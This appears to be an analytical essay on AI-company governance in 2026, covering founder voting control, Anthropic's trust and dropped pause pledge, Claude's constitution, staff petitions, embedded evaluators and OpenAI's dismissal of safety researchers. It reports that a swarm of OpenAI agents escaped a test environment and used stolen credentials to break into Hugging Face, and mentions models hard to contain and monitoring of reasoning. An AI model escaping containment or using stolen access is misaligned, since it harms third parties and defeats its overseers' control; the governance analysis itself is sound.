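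The reason for giving the founders extra votes is better documented. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* says the votes are meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing. The company also asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

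Some employees do care about the trust. One defended it online, arguing that Anthropic needed a legally binding way to stop shareholders' interests from gradually taking over, and added that they trusted the current leaders. Founders with a permanent majority can offer much the same protection from shareholders, so someone with this view might welcome Class F too.

In the prospectus, Anthropic does treat its staff as important to the business. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, it lists a culture that promotes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among its core advantages. Mowshowitz titled part of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", echoing the slogan OpenAI's employees posted in support of Altman in 2023. Companies going public routinely tell investors that they depend on key people, so the prospectus's statement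 about culture is only weak evidence that Anthropic's staff have bargaining power, and no evidence that they wanted limits on the founders.

### Doubts about the trustees

A trust with enough power could still fail if its trustees didn't understand what the company was doing. Lichtenberg lists four trustees, and the fifth position was vacant. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined that October.

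These trustees are accomplished, and Bernanke in particular is used to making unpopular decisions, but none of them built a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Trustees without technical knowledge may have to rely on the executives they are supposed to oversee, or on researchers willing to contradict those executives. Some critics have therefore proposed that the trust hire its own full-time staff, whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss.

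Trustees who choose their own successors could also harm the mission they are meant to protect. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to defend the ice cream brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of academics use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians will hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intend. The academics had OpenAI's foundation in mind, but Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors too. This risk makes it reasonable for somebody to be able to override the trustees, but it is less clear why that power should belong to the people the trustees are meant to check.

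Defenders of the trust have replied that "powerless" is too strong a word, since a US president isn't powerless just because Congress can override a veto or remove the president from office. They also argue that a better-prepared OpenAI board might have won its fight with Altman, because prediction markets often gave him less than an even chance of returning soon while he was out of his job. I find this a persuasive reply to the claim that trustees can do nothing. The trustees have the formal power to start a fight with the founders, and they might win it with good preparation and a divided staff.

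### The dropped commitment to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Keeping that promise could have cost the company a great deal. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally under set conditions.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued similarly in the new policy that if the more careful developers stopped, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that a single company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments.

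Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It separately listed what it thought the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but its own leaders would judge whether both were true.

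The argument about competitors is serious. If one of five equally advanced companies in a race stops for six months, the other four will probably build the next dangerous model at about the same time as before. But every company in a race can reason this way, so a promise to pause that depends on the competition will rarely lead to a pause. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and welcomed the greater openness, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

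The pause commitment was never binding, because Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the trust. The board did so less than two and a half years after the company first published the policy, when competition had made the commitment harder to keep. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in the same month, although one of those now serving, Vas Narasimhan, joined only in April. No trustee is known to have objected publicly to the policy change.

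Nobody is known to have resigned over it either. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic that month, but he didn't ask for any rule. Zarkesh stayed another six months, and Coxon joined after the company had dropped the promise. Some employees may have protested internally. Others supported the change, including Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work who had joined Anthropic. He publicly defended the new version and accepted much of the responsibility for it.

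Karnofsky's role makes it harder to see the change as leaders overruling a worried staff. Someone who takes the risks of AI very seriously can think it would be useless for one company to pause alone, and would then have no reason to threaten to leave when Anthropic dropped the commitment. Dropping it doesn't seem to have hurt recruiting, since the company's workforce kept growing rapidly through September.

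Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as confirming the new position. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but other measures to slow AI development would have to cover the whole industry. A month later, however, Amodei announced a training delay, which showed that Anthropic's leaders were willing to slow down alone. They chose when to slow down and for how long, whereas under the 2023 policy they were supposed to stop even if they wanted to continue.

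### Claude's constitution and who can rewrite it

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic raises the same concern as *AI-Enabled Coups*, that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help someone seize power. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier or an official might. Claude should judge whether someone's use of power is legitimate by considering whether they are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other institutions can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

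The constitution also distinguishes between Anthropic and the individuals who work there. If a group within Anthropic tries to bypass the company's official processes for training and overseeing Claude, Claude need not give that group its usual cooperation. In principle this covers a chief executive acting alone, so if Amodei secretly asked Claude to help him rig a board election, Claude should refuse him as it would refuse a stranger.

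But because Claude isn't supposed to resist official retraining, the constitution's passage on power protects people only as long as Anthropic's official processes work. Executives who control those processes could approve a weaker version and train the next model on it, and no public rule requires the trust's consent. They might not even have to change the constitution, since it applies only to general-use Claude models and allows Anthropic to train specialised models that don't fully follow it.

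The passage still makes abuse harder as long as retraining a model takes many people. An executive would have to ask engineers to remove a safeguard the company has publicly described, and some would want to know why. Any of them could refuse or tell a director. This is one of the more realistic ways safety-minded researchers could restrain a leader without leaving, but it will stop working if AI agents take over the training.

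Anthropic could make the passage a binding limit by requiring the trustees' consent to change it and by letting an outside tester check that internal models also follow it. Mowshowitz's objection that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend applies much less to one passage than to the whole document. The trustees would also have to be willing to refuse the founders and would need protection from being overridden.

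## Pressure from researchers who stay

Employees use voice when they sign petitions or argue with executives in the company's chat channels, and an engineer who refused to weaken Claude's constitution would be using it too. None of them has to resign, but their complaints carry more weight if they could credibly leave.

As an invented example, suppose 400 employees sign a letter, including 50 researchers who would each cost the company $20 million to lose. If executives expect 2% of those researchers to leave if the letter is ignored, ignoring it costs $20 million on average. If a rival with stronger governance starts hiring and executives then expect 20% to leave, ignoring it costs $200 million on average.

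A petition also shows employees how many colleagues agree with them. Some employees may be willing to leave only if 30 others would too, so they all stay while nobody knows how many feel that way. Signing doesn't commit anyone to leave, but a long list of names makes a joint threat easier to organise later.

The staff who won Altman's return in November 2023 had two advantages. They could see that nearly everyone had signed the letter demanding it, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the attempt to remove Altman. No later staff campaign at an AI company is known to have had a standing job offer.

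### Google's weapons pledge

Google has the longest record of what happens after staff win a concession without leaving. In 2017 it began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to adopt and enforce a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published AI Principles in which Google pledged not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

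Pressure from employees probably caused this change. Google met most of their demands within about two months, even though no regulator was demanding the change and the company wanted the Pentagon as a customer. Fewer than 5% of Google's staff had signed, but the company was competing hard for AI specialists, and the resignations showed that some objectors were serious.

However, nobody outside management could enforce the pledge. Google's leaders wrote the principles, decided what counted as a weapon, and went on selling other services to the armed forces. In February 2025, after six years and eight months, they removed the passage on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

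Employees who objected in 2025 had less leverage than those who objected in 2018. Protest had become riskier, because Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By the end of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some American defence work, so an engineer who left Google over weapons would have struggled to find a leading AI company that refused such work.

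### Staff letters in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the administration moved to cut it off from government work. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI still signed an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, then tightened the agreement's wording on domestic surveillance after criticism from staff and the public.

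Anthropic's employees mostly agreed with Amodei's refusal, and they may have made it harder for him to reverse it. Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon. A chief executive who knows that a compromise will cause a revolt has less room to negotiate, even without a written rule against it. But this restraint covered what a customer could do with Claude, and Amodei's own use of it didn't come up.

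### The petition to pace AI development

In July 2026 employees across the industry asked for something much broader in a three-paragraph statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They thought that society might need more time, but that no company or country could easily slow down alone while its competitors pressed ahead. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

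The signatories wanted the means to slow down to exist before anyone needed them, though they were not asking for an immediate pause. Those means would require, for example, some way for rivals to check that a company had slowed down when it claimed to. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

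The petition eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. Of these, 394 came from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers the company had just fired. Those 394 signers would be about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 workforce, and presumably a larger share of its researchers.

Many of the signatories were the people whom employees would normally petition. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the effort from their official accounts within about a day. By contrast, the 2023 call for a pause that Musk helped lead came mostly from outside the leading companies. Some critics suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would favour them.

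The executives agreed with the petition, so it doesn't show whether staff can make them do anything. Its signatories directed their request to Washington, and a company could support it without changing its plans. On 28 August, a month after endorsing it, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, as Nolan reported. The signatories had said that companies couldn't be expected to slow down alone, so endorsing the petition didn't commit OpenAI to slowing its own work.

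If governments did build such tools, they could set a binding limit on how fast a company trained its models. Like the ban Sanders proposed, that limit would not restrict how executives used the models the company already had.

Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, both signed the petition. Zuckerberg published his opposition the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu. There is no sign that his scientists' signatures changed his position, and nobody is known to have threatened to leave over the disagreement.

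### Brockman's donation and the state bills

OpenAI's staff had a clearer effect on Greg Brockman's political spending. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation or a halt to data centre construction (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In late September 2026 Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

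The reversal came about five weeks before the midterm elections, after the group had spent tens of millions of dollars. Brockman had no plans to give again, but he didn't promise not to. Neither he nor OpenAI adopted a rule against executives financing such groups, so he remains free to fund the next campaign.

Yildirim presents the decision as a response to intense public backlash, while Lovely, who obtained internal Slack messages, credits employees. Lovely's account starts on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's approach to AI policy and politics, so OpenAI was dealing with its employees' views on the subject before the safety incidents of July. Brockman also announced his decision to staff, which suggests that they were one of his intended audiences. The employees probably deserve much of the credit, but the donation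 was unpopular, an election was approaching, and outside critics were giving Brockman the same advice.

OpenAI's employees also claim some credit for its better relations with state lawmakers. Curi reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. A company has to obey an auditing law even if it later stops supporting it. Helping to pass such a law is therefore one of the few ways staff pressure could lead to a binding limit, even if the audits mostly concern models rather than leaders.

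Some of the better evidence that researchers influenced OpenAI's lobbying comes from people who disliked the result. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company and that it no longer led on policy. Officials who found OpenAI inconsistent had no reason to flatter its staff, but they may have overestimated the staff's influence, since a company's negotiators can conveniently blame employees when they change position. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner.

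### How much access embedded evaluators have

On 12 September Altman followed Amodei in promising outside evaluators access like an employee's. Two months later, the two companies' programmes differed considerably.

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says embedded evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how staff build and deploy them, speak directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it is closer to the industry than a nonprofit evaluator would be.

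Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit, access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is also an evaluator.

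On 5 November, METR published its first report under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe which conclusions depended on unpublished evidence.

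Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. But the report prompted calls outside the company for new rules on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four are credible choices, but most have narrow assignments. The table compares their access with METR's at Anthropic.

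| Evaluator | Team and length | What it examines | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic can remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | Free discussion only with pre-approved employees |
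| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it and also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control of its report apart from redactions, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

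Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar rights when explaining the limits of its work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The evaluators would therefore be a poor channel for an employee who wanted to report an executive.

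Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. She thought interviews mattered because employees point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

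Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and didn't mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. The pilot could still lead to broader access, so it is too early to call that pledge broken. But the episode shows how freely a chief executive can reinterpret a commitment that only he can enforce.

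None of the announced assessments covers executives' own use of models. Apollo will look at internal use, but only to check whether the models misbehave, so a model that faithfully helps an executive do something improper would pass. Anthropic's broader definition gives an evaluator more room to notice improper use. The Transluce agreement is more promising in one respect, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. At least some of what outsiders learn will therefore reach people who can stop a release.

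### Whether incidents and politics explain the changes

The main rival explanation for what the companies did is July's intrusion into Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. Huxiu says the intrusion triggered the petition, which appeared about a week later, and quotes Altman calling the intrusion the first safety incident he had felt physically.

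The intrusion explains embedded evaluators especially well. Outside testers had usually examined models shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would want evaluators inside the company during training, whether or not a researcher had asked for them. Anthropic's promise then gave OpenAI a reason to match it, and the White House accord gave both companies a reason to follow through.

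An intrusion into another company's servers doesn't explain Brockman's decision nearly as well. It may have made his opposition to regulation more embarrassing, but critics had attacked the donation itself, and OpenAI was already discussing political activity with staff in June. The state bills are an intermediate case, because the company had new evidence that its models were dangerous, employees who wanted regulation, and an electorate that was becoming hostile to AI.

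The effects of staff pressure and incidents are also hard to separate because incidents influence companies partly by prompting staff to act. Researchers investigated the intrusion, understood how serious it was and then signed the petition. If OpenAI's employees had been indifferent, its executives might have treated the episode as only a security fault. Testing this would require a company that had a similar incident but whose employees did not press for change.

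Meta is a rough comparison case, since Zuckerberg didn't join his counterparts in supporting the request. Some of Meta's senior scientists signed the petition and the company faced the same national politics, but the Hugging Face intruders weren't its agents. This fits the view that incidents matter more than signatures, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Zuckerberg disagreed and had enough votes to ignore everybody else.

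### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October, the day after news of Brockman's reversal, OpenAI disclosed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can use it to monitor the models, and both had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the petition popularized.

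OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that it had dismissed them over safety or for speaking out. It later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly described a specific violation.

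The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which they posted on X on 8 October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without explaining what he had done wrong. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation.

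Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about the negotiations, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

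Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to act. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three also denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

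Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. The researchers have an obvious interest in describing their conduct as normal. But if OpenAI's rules were as clear as it maintains, it should have been able to tell each of them in writing which rule they had broken, and Korbak says nobody put anything in writing.

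Their letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise on embedded evaluators, stop development that would make models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outside organisations, including through clear rules on what employees may share. In a memo that OpenAI gave to NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

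The dismissals show how an employer can respond to pressure from its staff without conceding anything. OpenAI couldn't fire all 394 employees who had signed the petition, and it didn't want to, since its chief scientist was among them. The three people it dismissed, who dealt directly with outsiders, were much easier to lose. They probably had good options elsewhere, since Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found Apollo Research and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Good options let researchers speak with less fear for their careers, but they protect a researcher's job only if the company wants to keep that person.

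### Speech and outside assessment since the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues warned that the firings had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next. The fear is plausible, since employees had seen people lose their jobs over work that had recently seemed ordinary. It is also hard to measure from outside, because concerns that nobody raises go unrecorded. A monthly count of safety concerns raised inside OpenAI before and after October would help, but the company hasn't published one.

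OpenAI has continued working with METR. The researchers' worst fear for outside assessment was that the company might use the firings as a pretext for ending that work. In November, OpenAI gave METR one of the less restricted assignments, in which METR sets its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitoring systems.

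However, contact between staff and evaluators has become more formal. During the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak worked closely with METR under policies that were still being developed. Under the terms that Apollo describes, OpenAI approves which employees may talk freely, and it must confirm what they say before evaluators can publish it on the basis of those conversations. These terms meet the researchers' request for clearer rules, since approved employees know they are allowed to talk, but they do so by giving the company more control over the conversations the researchers wanted to protect.

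Evaluators may become cautious as well. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It may have considered them none of its business, but it also has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with OpenAI, because it needs the company's permission to enter the building.

### Staff doubts about releasing the strongest models

Open debate continued after the dismissals. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

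Staff were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay six days later.

If a company keeps a model internal, criminals can't misuse it and customers can't be harmed by it, but the company's leaders may have the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Suppose a company withholds a model that can find flaws in any government's computer systems, and keeps no independent record of its use. The public is then safer from other people who might misuse the model, but not from those who control the company.

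At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would also have fewer releases it could halt. Employees who persuade their leaders to withhold a model would therefore need a second concession, such as logs of internal use that the leaders can't edit, to avoid increasing those leaders' power. No public account of the November debate mentions such a demand.

### What staff asked for

The table groups the main staff demands by subject and grades what followed each one. Three of the demands come from the letter by Korbak and colleagues, who had lost their jobs by then but wrote on behalf of the people still at OpenAI.

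| Demand | Subject | What followed | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End Project Maven and never build weapons (Google, 2018) | Military use | Contract lapsed; pledge made, then removed in 2025 | Revocable policy, since revoked |
| Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons (Google and OpenAI, 2026) | Military use | OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, then tightened the terms | Not a limit on leaders' own use |
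| Develop tools to pace AI development | Public policy | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request | Statement |
| Cooperate with state regulation (OpenAI) | Public policy | Support for bills in Illinois and California | Statement |
| Stop funding Leading the Future (OpenAI) | An executive's political spending | Brockman dropped a second donation | Statement |
| Honour the promise of embedded evaluators (OpenAI) | Model safety | Pilots with restricted access | Revocable policy |
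| Keep models monitorable (OpenAI) | Model safety | A research leader agreed | Statement |
| Protect work with outside safety groups (OpenAI) | Staff protection | Agreement in principle; approved contacts | Revocable policy |
| Hold back the strongest models (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Model safety | Both said they might slow releases | Statement |

Five of the nine demands concerned model safety or public policy, two concerned military customers, and one would have protected staff. Only the objection to Brockman's donation concerned a leader's own actions, and it was about his money rather than his authority at OpenAI. None of the nine would have let anyone overrule or dismiss a chief executive, or restricted what executives could do with the company's models.

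The count depends on how one divides the demands, and it leaves out employees' private requests. Someone may have suggested on an internal Slack channel, for example, that the company log executives' model use. But the public demands come from several companies and more than 1,300 people, so the absence of that demand among them is unlikely to be due to which documents leaked.

This likely has a few causes. Researchers see test results that alarm them but rarely see how executives use a model, so they have less to object to. They can also ask for safer models alongside their leaders, as they did in the petition, whereas asking for an independent log of the chief executive's activity implies distrust of someone who may have hired them. Many trust their leaders, or would rather work for them than for a rival's. An employee who thinks Amodei is the best person to run Anthropic can still want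 him to keep a log for whoever comes next, but it is harder to organise colleagues around that than around a model that has just broken into another company.
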